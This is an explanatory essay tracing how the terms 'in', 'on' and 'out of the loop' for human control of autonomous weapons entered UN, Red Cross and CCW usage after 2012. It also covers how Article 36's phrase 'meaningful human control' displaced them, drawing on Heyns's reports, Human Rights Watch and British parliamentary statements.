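# In, on and out of the loop: how three terms for human control of weapons entered UN and Red Cross usage after 2012, and why "meaningful human control" displaced them

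## The three loop categories and the bodies that took them up

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. States have discussed such weapons in UN forums since 2013, and much of the discussion has been about how to describe the role people still have in their use. At first, the three usual terms described a human as "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". Within about a year, many diplomats had adopted another phrase, "meaningful human control", which serves a different purpose.

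### The loop and the human's place in it

The loop is the cycle of finding a target, choosing it and attacking it. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) lists tasks within this cycle that include tracking and identifying possible targets, pointing them out to an operator, aiming, deciding which to engage and in what order, timing the shot, and steering the munition to the target. Machines took over some of these tasks long ago. The Zaunkönig, a German torpedo of the Second World War, steered itself towards the noise of a ship's propeller. The loop terms concern only who or what picks the specific target and starts the attack.

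Armed forces have reasons to want people out of this cycle. Military writers speak of an "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act). Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) explain in *Out of the Loop* that the aim is to complete it faster than the enemy. A person who must approve every shot slows the cycle. A distant operator also needs a communications link, which the enemy can jam.

With a human in the loop, the weapon applies force to a target only on a human command. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* described the Predator and Reaper drones that the United States flew over Afghanistan as working this way. The pilot might be on the other side of the world, and the aircraft's sensors might find the target, but a person made the final decision to fire. Scharre and Horowitz also place a homing missile launched at an enemy aircraft in this category, even though the pilot may have no way to recall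 it, because the pilot chose the target.

A weapon with a human on the loop can select and attack targets itself while a human watches and can override it, an arrangement also called supervised autonomy. The Patriot, an American land-based air and missile defence system, can operate this way. People set the rules for what counts as a threat, the system fires at whatever meets them, and the operators can halt it. Scharre and Horowitz found that at least 30 countries had such defences or were developing them, because a salvo of incoming missiles leaves too little time for anyone to approve each interception. The lack of time also means that operators may be unable to prevent a mistaken engagement, though they can still shut the system down before it makes another.

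With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets with no human input after activation. The Israeli Harpy is the standard example. Its crew launches it towards an area, where it flies a search pattern until it detects a radar that fits its criteria, then dives into the radar and destroys it. Scharre and Horowitz compare it with the HARM, an American anti-radar missile. The HARM stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, so it is useless unless the crew has already located a radar. The Harpy can fly for more than two and a half hours. A weapon like the Harpy may have a sensor no more sophisticated than a homing missile's, but its endurance allows people to launch it without knowing what it will hit.

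Schmitt and Thurnher point out that people still have to program a fully autonomous weapon and decide to use it in a particular place. "Out of the loop" refers to the choice of each target, not to these earlier steps.

In November 2012 the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch and a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, which used all three loop categories. Two days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which sorted weapons into semi-autonomous, human-supervised autonomous and autonomous, without any loop wording. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called the directive the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons.

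The two schemes nearly match, and Schmitt and Thurnher paired them term by term. But the Pentagon counted every weapon that can select and engage targets by itself as autonomous, supervised or not. Human Rights Watch used "fully autonomous" only for out-of-the-loop weapons and for on-the-loop weapons supervised so little that they are effectively out of the loop. A well-supervised Patriot battery is therefore autonomous under the Pentagon's definition but not fully autonomous under Human Rights Watch's.

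A weapon can also move between categories. *Losing Humanity* describes Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, as a system whose operator has an instant to decide whether to give the command to fire, which would put the human in the loop. A few months later Schmitt and Thurnher listed it as human-supervised, noting that it can run automatically with an operator able to intervene. Both descriptions can be true of the same battery at different times, because the categories describe how a weapon is being operated, and they apply to one function at a time. Scharre and Horowitz remark that a landmine and a toaster both have the human out of the loop once they are switched on.

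### Who wrote the later texts, and what force they have

None of the documents that brought these terms into UN and Red Cross usage binds states. They differ in who endorsed them, which affects how significant a change in wording is.

A UN special rapporteur is an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 states. Rapporteurs serve in a personal capacity, do not represent their own countries and may hold a mandate for at most six years, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Special Procedures*. Christof Heyns, the special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, was therefore speaking for himself when he used the loop terms in his report of April 2013. He recommended a moratorium, but the Council had no duty to act on it. A rapporteur can reliably get a hearing, however, and states debated his report on 30 May 2013. Article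 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013) describes this as their first discussion of fully autonomous weapons in any international forum.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation in Geneva that is neither a state nor part of the UN. It acts as guardian of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which obliges attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to refrain from attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, and to take precautions. The ICRC cannot make law, but lawyers on opposite sides of an argument cite its publications. Human Rights Watch, which wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons, relied on a 1987 ICRC commentary that it called authoritative. Schmitt and Thurnher, who opposed a ban, used the ICRC's study of customary law to judge which rules are customary, though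 they listed it among non-binding compilations.

As part of its work on autonomous weapons, the ICRC held expert meetings in March 2014 and March 2016. The second produced the ICRC's report *Expert Meeting on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). Such reports summarise discussions, so a term in them may be a speaker's rather than the ICRC's own.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty that prohibits or restricts particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. In 2013 the parties agreed to take up what they call lethal autonomous weapons systems. They held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous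 weapons systems* notes that states outside the treaty, international organisations and NGOs may also attend.

The papers that come out of this process vary a good deal in weight. The chair of the 2014 meeting submitted its report, which recorded what delegations said and committed none of them. A report that the GGE adopts carries more weight because any state can block it, including military powers such as the United States and Russia, but it is still not a treaty. Sometimes the group fails to agree, as in its 2020 session, which ended in April 2021 with only a chairperson's summary. In November 2026 the parties gave themselves until 2028 to work out a possible accord, without committing themselves to binding rules. A phrase enters an agreed CCW text only if no state blocks it, so its absence may mean that it failed to persuade only a few governments.

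The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is an autonomous research institute within the UN, and its publications carry the UN's name but little of its authority. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) states that its views are UNIDIR's own and not necessarily those of the UN or UNIDIR's sponsors. The Netherlands and Switzerland funded the project. UNIDIR writes largely for diplomats who have to take part in negotiations and want the options laid out, so its choice of terms can shape a debate even though no government has approved them.

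Article 36 is a British NGO named after the article of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. It has no vote in any of these forums. It writes briefing papers for delegates, including some for the CCW meetings of November 2013 and May 2014, and their phrases spread only if states choose to repeat them. UNIDIR credits Article 36 with coining "meaningful human control", so the term that displaced the loop categories came from one of the bodies with the least formal standing.

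### Categories and standards

The loop terms are categories that describe how people operate a weapon, while "meaningful human control" is a standard for how much control people must have. Article 36 proposed in April 2013 that people must keep substantive control over each individual attack.

Calling a Patriot battery "on the loop" is a factual claim that an observer could check by watching the crew. "Meaningful human control" is instead a standard that the battery can meet or fail. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) state it as a demand that all weapon systems "should remain under meaningful human control", and Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, likewise treats the phrase as a means of determining whether a proposed system complies.

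The operator of the C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, is on the loop. Human Rights Watch quotes the writer Peter W. Singer, who observed that this operator has only a veto, must use it within half a second, and will seldom want to contradict the machine. A crew with a full minute and a clear picture of what the gun is about to hit would also be on the loop. Anyone who accepts the second arrangement but objects to the first needs some idea of how much control is enough, which the category does not provide.

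Human Rights Watch had already faced this problem in 2012. When it counted barely supervised weapons as fully autonomous, it was judging the quality of the supervision, and a footnote in *Losing Humanity* mentions the importance of a "meaningful override". But it set no threshold for how limited supervision had to be before an on-the-loop weapon counted as fully autonomous.

Adding "must" can turn a category into a standard. "A human must be in the loop" is a clear rule, and many people have believed that the Pentagon adopted it. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2013), a press statement from May of that year, said that the Pentagon's directive required a human "in-the-loop" for the time being. A US colonel who worked on defences against drones made a similar claim in 2021, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* replied that he was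 wrong.

The directive's text supports CSIS. The Department of Defense required designers to build these weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever force is used. This standard is flexible. The directive allowed supervised weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they did not select humans as targets. Three senior officials had to approve a lethal weapon with the human out of the loop before formal development and again before it entered service, but the directive did not ban such weapons. The Pentagon replaced it in January 2023 with a new directive under the same title.

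Such a standard has its own drawback, since somebody must decide what "meaningful" or "appropriate" means. The ICRC reported after its 2016 meeting that government experts broadly agreed on the need to retain human control, which they variously called meaningful, appropriate or effective, but were less clear about what this meant. UNIDIR had described the main disagreement two years earlier. Some people take control to mean an operator makes every critical decision, including the decision to attack a given target. Others think good design and predictable behaviour can provide enough control without a human in the loop for each attack.

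Anyone who insists on a human decision for each target must reject the Harpy outright, while those who would accept control through design have to ask how it behaves and where its crew sends it. They would then need to consider the objection of Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor whom Human Rights Watch interviewed, that the Harpy cannot tell an air-defence radar from a radar that the enemy has put on the roof of a school.

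## The UN Special Rapporteur's report of April 2013

Christof Heyns's report appeared on the Human Rights Council's website on 26 April 2013, a few days after NGOs in London had launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) used the word "loop" in only five of his 126 paragraphs and in one heading. He used it first to explain which weapons he meant, and later to argue that machines should not decide to kill. The word does not appear in his conclusions or recommendations, where he asked states to halt the testing, production, transfer and use of what he called "lethal autonomous robotics" (LARs) until they had agreed on an international framework.

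### How Heyns used the three terms

In paragraph 38, Heyns defined LARs as robotic weapons that, after someone has activated them, can "select and engage targets without further intervention" from a person. This definition does not mention a loop. He called it widely used and noted that both the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch endorsed it. But the two classed supervised weapons differently, and paragraph 38 could be read as including or excluding them. A Patriot battery in automatic mode, for example, needs no further intervention to fire, but its crew can intervene.

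Heyns first mentioned the loop in paragraph 39. He described a robot as a machine with sensors, a processor that "decides" how to respond to what they detect, and parts that carry out the response. He wrote that the autonomy processors give robots is a continuum, with armed drones, which have "a human in the loop", at one end and LARs, where human beings are "out of the loop", at the other. Having humans "out of the loop" therefore distinguishes LARs, but Heyns did not say how far along the continuum a weapon must be to count as one. He conceded in paragraph 48 that bright lines are hard to find in robotics because development is incremental.

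Heyns explained in paragraph 40 that people "out of the loop" would still have some role in the weapon's use. In the scenario that planners then envisaged, they would stay in "what may be called the 'wider loop'". They would program the robot's ultimate goals, decide to activate it and, if necessary, deactivate it. The weapon would turn those goals into tasks and carry them out by itself. Schmitt and Thurnher made much the same point about programming and deployment but did not name this wider role.

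The idea of a wider loop makes the other terms less clear-cut. If programming and activating a weapon count as being in a loop, then every weapon has a human in some loop, and "out of the loop" means only that nobody chooses the individual targets. A government could accurately describe the same weapon as having the human out of the loop or in the wider loop, but the second description sounds much more reassuring. Heyns did not use it to reassure anyone, since he went on to ask for a moratorium on these weapons.

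In paragraph 41, Heyns doubted that a "human on the loop" would always have a real power to override the machine, because robots often make decisions in nanoseconds and the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind them. In such cases, he wrote, humans are "de facto out of the loop" and the machines are effectively lethal autonomous robotics (LARs).

Human Rights Watch had reached nearly the same conclusion about barely supervised weapons five months earlier. Heyns's version is more useful because he stated what might make supervision fail. An inspector could ask how long a crew has to react and what it can see on its screens. The answers depend on the weapon's surroundings as well as its design, so the same machine could be a LAR in one deployment and not in another. A manufacturer also could not take a weapon out of the class just by fitting an override button. But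 like Human Rights Watch, Heyns set no threshold for how many seconds a crew must have or how much a supervisor has to understand.

Heyns's list of existing weapons shows why a threshold matters. He wrote in paragraph 45 that nobody had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy, but his list of systems already in use included the C-RAM and the Phalanx, a ship's gun that automatically detects, tracks and engages incoming missiles and aircraft. An operator with half a second to veto a C-RAM burst closely resembles the supervisor of paragraph 41. The list also included the Harpy, which Heyns called an autonomous weapon system. He may have thought that these weapons fell short of "lethal" autonomy because they target missiles, shells and radars, but he did not say so. A Harpy that hits a radar can also kill the people operating it.

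### From description to moral argument

In paragraph 53, Heyns explained why states might want LARs, giving the usual military reasons of speed and unreliable communications. He wrote that humans had in some respects become the weakest link in the military arsenal and that armed forces were taking them out of the decision-making loop. The loop here is a process that a military planner wants to speed up, and the human is a slow part of it.

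Heyns gave "out of the loop" a different meaning in section G of the report, headed "Taking human decision-making out of the loop". He began by saying that most legal and moral codes assume that humans will make any decision to take a life. He cited the Hague Convention's requirement that a person command combatants, and the Martens Clause, a long-standing rule of the law of war that appeals to the principle of humanity. He then wrote, "Taking humans out of the loop also risks taking humanity out of the loop." The second "out of the loop" refers to something Heyns thought wrong rather than to how anyone operates a weapon.

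Heyns began with an argument from the philosopher Peter Asaro, who finds in IHL an implicit requirement that a human decide to use lethal force. On this view, nobody can delegate the decision to an automated process, and any death that results is an arbitrary deprivation of life. Even if LARs could comply with IHL and on average saved lives, Heyns wrote, one would still have to ask whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill. If it is, no level of technical performance could justify using them. This objection applies to killing enemy soldiers as well as civilians.

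He thought it might be wrong because a human being "somewhere" has to take the decision to initiate lethal force, and so take moral responsibility for each life lost. Delegating the decision removes a moment in which someone could have deliberated. He added that machines lack both morality and mortality. He compared the case with landmines, which states had banned partly for such reasons.

Heyns anticipated many of his opponents' arguments, including that robots do not act from revenge, panic or fear, and that a robot can hold its fire until someone shoots at it, when a frightened soldier might shoot first. Some writers went further and suggested that if robots complied with the law better than soldiers, states might have a duty to use them. Heyns answered that soldiers commit atrocities but also sometimes show mercy that the law does not require, while a machine calibrated to the legal minimum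 would never do more than the law requires.

The word "somewhere" weakens the argument, because a commander who programs a weapon and launches it at an enemy position has also decided to initiate lethal force, in what Heyns called the wider loop. If that decision is enough, his argument does not apply to LARs. He clearly thought it was not enough, because he described LARs as machines that decide to kill. But he never explained why activating the weapon does not count, or how close a human decision must be to each death. Anyone applying the moral argument to a particular weapon needs answers to both questions, and the loop terms do not provide them.

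In paragraph 108 of the report, Heyns quoted the Pentagon directive's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgement", but he did not connect this standard with the terms in, on and out of the loop. He praised the directive as an important initiative and described it as imposing a form of moratorium. That description overstated the restriction, because senior officials could approve the weapons it covered.

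### Where the loop wording came from

Heyns put "in", "on" and "out of" the loop in quotation marks, which suggests that he was repeating terms already in use, but he gave no footnote for any of them. In nearby footnotes, he cited the roboticist Ronald Arkin, Noel Sharkey, and a study of military robots by Patrick Lin and colleagues for his definitions in general. For the definition of LARs he cited the Pentagon's directive, a British defence ministry paper on unmanned aircraft and *Losing Humanity*. He credited the description of a robot's parts to Peter W. Singer's book *Wired for War*. These footnotes do not establish which work, if any, he took the three terms from.

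The best evidence that Heyns drew on Human Rights Watch is his wording. *Losing Humanity* has the same three positions, and in both texts the person on the loop can "override" the robot. Both also treat nominal supervision as no supervision. Wareham (2013), in *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, recorded that Heyns consulted members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch coordinated, while preparing his report, and that they gave him input on several occasions. He probably took the three-way division from Human Rights Watch, but this is an inference from the similarity of the texts and his contact with the campaign. The Human Rights Watch (2013) review of US policy, which matched the group's categories to the directive's, can be ruled out as a source because it is dated 15 April, six days after Heyns's report.

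UN documents had used the language of the loop before *Losing Humanity* was published. Philip Alston, Heyns's predecessor as special rapporteur, wrote about robotic weapons in a report to the UN General Assembly dated August 2010. He wrote that a human chose the target and fired the weapon in the lethal systems then in use, so there was "in military terminology, a 'man in the loop'". He expected that as machines became able to respond in microseconds or nanoseconds, humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. He also noted that several countries were reportedly deploying or developing systems that could take humans out of the lethal decision-making loop altogether.

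Alston gave two examples of these last systems. Israel had mounted remote-controlled machine guns on watchtowers along its border with Gaza. A soldier decided whether to fire them, but there were plans for a "closed loop" in which nobody would need to intervene. South Korea was testing a sentry gun, the SGR-1, near its border with the North. Human commanders decided whether it should fire, though according to press reports it could also fire on its own.

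He was also sceptical about supervision. He wrote that "man-on-the-loop" systems raised the concern that engineers were developing technology that people could not supervise effectively or lawfully. He cited research in which operators' performance fell by an average of 50 per cent when they controlled even two unmanned aircraft at once. The possibility that one person may have too many machines to watch is a third reason to doubt the human on the loop, besides the speed and lack of information that Heyns would mention in 2013.

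All three positions, and the doubt about the middle one, were already in a UN text in 2010. Alston used them to describe a trend rather than to classify weapons, with the human moving from "in" to "on" and perhaps out of the loop altogether as the technology improved. Human Rights Watch turned the positions into three classes of weapon two years later, and Heyns then arranged them along a continuum. Which systems belonged in which position was also unsettled in 2010, and Alston even named the Harpy among those with a man in the loop.

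Heyns certainly knew this text. He cited Alston's whole discussion of robots, pages 10 to 22, in a footnote. He had also presented the text to a General Assembly committee in 2010. The Express Tribune's report of his remarks quoted him using Alston's sentence about concerns that human rights and humanitarian actors had left "almost entirely unexamined". Alston's report also mentions nanoseconds, as Heyns does in paragraph 41.

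Alston did give a source for the move from "in" to "on" the loop, citing page 41 of the US Air Force's 2009 planning document, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009–2047*. Heyns cited the same page in 2013, but to show that armed forces were developing robotic weapons with various degrees of autonomy. The page was evidently well known among critics of these weapons. In slides dated 10 January 2013, Sharkey (2013) put the words "Man-in-the-loop progresses to Man-on-the-loop" under the title of the Air Force plan. This part of the loop vocabulary can therefore be traced, through a footnote, from an American military plan to a UN report.

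By 2013 the phrases were common enough that Heyns may not have needed a particular source. Singer (2009) had already titled an essay on armed robots *In the Loop*. Schmitt and Thurnher cited an article by the lawyer Markus Wagner, *Taking Humans Out of the Loop*, whose title resembles the heading of Heyns's section G. Heyns cited a different paper by Wagner, so he may have seen this title, but nothing shows that he borrowed it.

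The term "wider loop" seems to have entered UN usage with paragraph 40 of Heyns's report. Alston did not use it in his discussion of robots, and Heyns introduced it with "what may be called", as a writer does when proposing a label. Dutch officials later adopted it.

### The debate of 30 May 2013

Heyns presented his report to the Human Rights Council on 30 May. Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, counted about two dozen states that spoke about robotic weapons, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Speakers also delivered joint statements for the European Union, the Organization of the Islamic Conference, and the Latin American and Caribbean states. Wareham published transcripts of 26 statements by states, groups of states, the UN's disarmament office and NGOs.

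Only the European Union used a loop term in those transcripts. Its delegate agreed with Heyns that IHL governs the use of weapons, including those that select targets "without a human in-the-loop". The British delegate then repeated the point for his own government and credited it to the EU, but spoke of weapons that select and engage targets "without human agency". Nine of the 26 transcripts come from UN interpreters' English, so a speaker might have used an equivalent idiom in French or Spanish that the interpreter did not carry over. Even so, nearly all the speakers who used English chose other words, although they had Heyns's three terms in front of them.

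Most speakers talked about decisions. France wanted to keep humans involved in the decision to open fire, and said that it neither had nor intended to acquire robotic weapons able to fire independently. Russia asked about the legal implications of delegating decisions from a human being to a machine. The UN's disarmament office asked how anyone could maintain accountability "when humans are no longer involved in the final decision". The speaker for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without "meaningful human intervention". Article 36 had used a similar phrase, "meaningful human control", the previous month.

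The United States, using the language of its own directive, identified a gap in the report's basic definition of LARs in paragraph 38. Its delegate observed that some existing weapons already met that definition. For decades, he said, the United States had operated Aegis and Patriot missile defences that could run in a "human-supervised autonomous mode". If he was right, a moratorium on the use of LARs would have covered air defences that dozens of countries relied on. Heyns could have answered from paragraph 41 that a properly supervised Patriot is not a LAR, because its crew can actually override it. But then the definition would have had to say that the power to intervene is enough to exclude a weapon, and someone would have had to judge whether a given crew had that power.

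The states disagreed about what to do. Pakistan wanted a ban. Sierra Leone and Cuba supported the moratorium. The United Kingdom considered existing law sufficient and was the only state to oppose a ban openly. China thought the issue needed more study.

Delegations also disagreed about where to discuss the issue. This mattered more for the later vocabulary because the choice of forum decided which diplomats would choose the words. The EU, Austria, the United Kingdom and the United States all thought the Human Rights Council was the wrong place or doubted its expertise. The American delegate asked for a forum focused on IHL that would include technical and military experts and states interested in acquiring such weapons. France named the CCW, arguing that it could best bring together the necessary legal, technical and military knowledge. Brazil also suggested the CCW for any future rules,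 but supported Heyns's proposal for a panel of experts under the UN's human rights machinery. Pakistan pointed to the CCW's protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for banning a weapon early.

Heyns replied that the issue belonged to both the disarmament and human rights communities. According to Ain o Salish Kendra's *Human Rights Council Hold Dialogue on Extrajudicial and Summary Executions* (2013), a reposted UN summary of the meeting, he saw wide acceptance that further work was needed and wanted bodies in both fields to share it. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records that 117 parties to the CCW agreed in November 2013 to hold a meeting of experts the following May. Their name for the subject kept the word "lethal" from Heyns's term but dropped "robotics".

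### Heyns's change of terms in 2014

Heyns's next report to the United Nations Human Rights Council, dated 1 April 2014, had a short section headed "Autonomous weapons systems". He welcomed the CCW's decision but warned against leaving the subject to disarmament bodies alone, because experience with drones suggested that states would also use autonomous weapons outside armed conflict. The section doesn't use the loop terms. In an earlier passage of the report, which *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems* reprints, Heyns wrote that drones have human operators on the ground who decide whom to target and when to release force, while autonomous weapons would select and engage targets without further human intervention. A year earlier he had made the same distinction using "in" and "out of" the loop.

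In a footnote to a second report that year, to the United Nations General Assembly, he explained why he had dropped the word "lethal". On reflection, he wrote, it "unduly restricts the discussion", because it leaves out weapons that police might use to injure or subdue people without killing them. He had found companies selling drones that could fire tasers, pepper spray or rubber bullets at crowds, and he expected autonomous versions to follow. He therefore used the term "autonomous weapons systems", which he defined in nearly the same words as LARs. The CCW kept "lethal" in its own term.

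Police drones also showed that having a human in the loop may not resolve concerns about a weapon. A person steers a police drone and decides when it fires, yet Heyns questioned whether such a weapon should be as readily lawful in policing as in war. Police officers have a stronger duty than soldiers to consider each person's circumstances and intentions, and a drone generally cannot make an arrest. UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights* reported that he told the General Assembly a remote-controlled drone "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do". He objected to the quality of the operator's involvement, even though the operator was in the loop.

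By then Heyns had begun to use the new phrase, though more in speech than in his reports. The University of Pretoria's *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems* quotes him after the ICRC's expert meeting of March 2014, when he hoped to set out some elements of "meaningful human control" in his next General Assembly report. The part of that report on unmanned weapons does not use the phrase or describe its elements, and Heyns referred readers to his May talk at the CCW for his fuller views on autonomous weapons and human rights. The university's *A drone is not a cop* reproduces a press statement for the report's presentation on 22 October, though, which does contain the words "no longer have meaningful control".

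## Article 36 and the phrase "meaningful human control", 2013

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a short paper on British policy that the NGO Article 36 published in April, the month Heyns's report came out. A retrospective by one of the concept's original authors, on the website of the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, credits the wording to Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36. The NGO had called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012. *Killer Robots* made that ban part of a broader demand for a rule of international law requiring meaningful human control over every individual attack.

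### Earlier talk of human control

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics founded by Noel Sharkey, Peter Asaro and two colleagues, at first used the older terms for human control. Its *Mission Statement* (2009) proposed a ban on armed autonomous systems and limits on the range and weapons of "man in the loop" systems.

In October 2010 a majority of the participants at an experts' workshop in Berlin endorsed the Berlin Statement, which does not mention a loop. They held that it was unacceptable for machines to "control, determine, or decide upon the application of force", and that at least one person must be personally responsible and legally accountable for each such decision. They ended by warning of "the loss of human control" over security, lethal force and the conduct of war. Other participants disagreed with details of the text or with its ethics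 and strategy. The majority expected that negotiators would need to define the principle more rigorously and might make exceptions for long-customary uses of automation.

By 2013 Article 36's staff belonged to ICRAC, so they very probably knew the Berlin Statement. Its supporters had written that people might lose control, but had not asked how much a person needs to have any control at all. British ministers gave Article 36 a reason to raise that question.

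### What British ministers had promised

On 26 March 2013 the House of Lords questioned Lord Astor, a junior defence minister, about autonomous weapons. Hansard's *Armed Forces* (2013) records him distinguishing automatic systems from fully autonomous ones. An automatic system, he said, reacts the same way each time to a limited number of stimuli, like a car changing gear. A fully autonomous one would use artificial intelligence to make high-level decisions, and its results might not be fully predictable. He then assured the House that weapons would "always—always—be under human control".

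A few minutes earlier he had said that some naval defences could operate in automatic mode, but that naval personnel would always be involved in "setting the parameters". He evidently saw no conflict between the two statements. A ship's gun that fires by itself is under human control if choosing its settings counts as control.

The Ministry of Defence had gone further in a 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft. The note described an aircraft that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may authorise an attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without consulting a human. It said this would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system had properly assessed the principles of IHL and satisfied the rules of engagement. The ministry admitted that distinction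 and proportionality would be particularly hard for a machine, and thought the necessary artificial intelligence was probably less than 15 years away.

Drone Wars UK (2011) had quoted this passage two years before Article 36 discussed it, together with the ministry's statement in the same note that it "currently has no intention" of developing weapons that operate without human intervention. The two statements are compatible, since a government can decline to build a weapon it believes to be lawful. But the restraint then depends on policy, which a later minister can change.

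Elsewhere in the note, the UK Ministry of Defence (2011) was more cautious. It wrote that legal responsibility rests with the last person to order a specific activity, assuming the system continues to behave predictably after the order. The ministry expected predictability to fall as missions and surroundings became more complex. The person responsible would therefore have to supervise long and complex missions throughout, using a two-way data link to the aircraft, though not necessarily a continuous one. The ministry also wrote that the role of "the human in the loop" had until then been a legal requirement "which we now see being eroded". This is hard to reconcile with its confidence that an aircraft firing on its own sensors would be entirely legal. The ministry has since withdrawn and replaced the note.

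### What "meaningful" was for

Article 36 welcomed the ministers' promise and said that, taken literally, it permanently ruled out fully autonomous weapons. The doctrine note put this in doubt, so the NGO asked the government to "commit to, and elaborate, meaningful human control over individual attacks". It listed three requirements and said there might be more.

Article 36 set out three requirements for meaningful human control. First, the operator and the people planning an attack need to know enough about the target area, why a specific object has been suggested as a target, the mission's aims, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that setting. Second, a human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome.

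A person who only sets the mission's parameters does not meet these requirements. Article 36 pointed out that a human would set some parameters for any fully autonomous weapon anyone envisaged, so if that were enough, the promise of human control would exclude no weapon. Heyns had put programming and activation in the "wider loop" without explaining why they did not amount to a human decision to kill. Article 36's requirements suggest that they fall short because the person who programs a weapon may know nothing about the particular objects it later attacks.

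For the same reason, Article 36 tied control to the individual attack. It accepted that one attack may include several targets, but argued that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each call for timely thought about the target, the context and the likely effects.

Article 36 also objected that the ministry had misunderstood the law in its doctrine note. The ministry had treated proportionality as a problem that a machine might one day solve. Article 36 replied that better software would not help, because a commander must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage, and no formula fixes the point at which the harm becomes excessive. In its view, the rule requires a moral judgement from someone who is free to break it.

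Article 36 did not condemn every weapon that picks its own target, and noted that some anti-missile guns and "sensor-fuzed" munitions already did so. People who defended the use of these weapons argued that the operator understands what will trigger the sensor and controls where and for how long it is active. Such parameters can therefore contribute to control if they are tight enough. Article 36 complained that the ministry had given no guidance on how tight they must be.

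Article 36 wanted a treaty. It argued that if British ministers thought fully autonomous weapons were already unlawful, they should say so and support a text that made this explicit, and that if they thought the weapons lawful, that was another reason to change the law. A later commentary, the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?*, finds the use of the central term in Article 36's paper confusing, and connects it with states' duty to review new weapons. Article 36's paper discusses these reviews mainly to argue that Britain could hardly conduct them without first defining the human involvement it required.

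The government answered in the House of Commons on 17 June 2013. According to Hansard (2013), the MP Paul Flynn asked how a fully autonomous weapon would differ from one already in use that worked entirely automatically once someone had set its parameters. Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, replied that "it is the setting of the parameters that is the human element". He said that nobody on a ship under missile attack needs to press a button for every shot. Article 36 had rejected this position two months earlier. Burt called lethal autonomous robotics "a step beyond" such defences, but he accepted Heyns's definition of lethal autonomous robotics, which the ship's defences arguably meet too. Lord Astor's distinction between predictable and unpredictable machines would have supported his case better, although it does not define the human's role.

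About seventeen months later, the government used the NGO's phrase. In a written answer of 17 November 2014, recorded in UK Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2014), Lord Astor called meaningful human control "an emergent concept" that Britain was working to define with interested parties. In the full answer, which Article 36 republished, he said that in British operations a human assessed every target and authorised every release of weapons. He said a human had to authorise the release even for the Phalanx, which acquires its own targets. He did not say whether one authorisation could cover a whole salvo.

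### The briefing papers for the CCW

In November 2013 Article 36 took the phrase to Geneva, where the parties to the CCW were about to decide whether to discuss autonomous weapons. On 14 November, Article 36 (2013) urged them to focus on how to define meaningful human control over individual attacks, which would keep the debate from being entirely about hypothetical machines. Human Rights Watch (2013) also used the phrase that day, but called for control "over targeting and kill decisions", without specifying individual attacks.

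Article 36 also circulated a memorandum, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), that addressed the loop terms directly. The NGO wrote that having a person "'in', 'on' or 'touching' 'the loop'" does not in itself ensure meaningful human control. Its example was someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. That person is in the loop in the strictest sense, because the weapon cannot fire without their command, but they have no basis for refusing to give it.

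Most of the memorandum dealt with weapons that armies already had, such as the SMArt 155 and the BONUS, which are sensor-fuzed artillery shells. A commander chooses an area and fires. The shell's sensors then search that area for something that matches a stored description, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the weapon strikes the first match. The commander cannot influence which object it strikes.

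Article 36 called the stored features "proxy indicators" because the sensor detects heat or shape, from which the user infers a military target. But a tractor, a lorry or a school bus also has a warm engine. A better sensor would solve only part of the problem, because the same object can be a lawful target in one place and protected from attack in another, or change status from one hour to the next.

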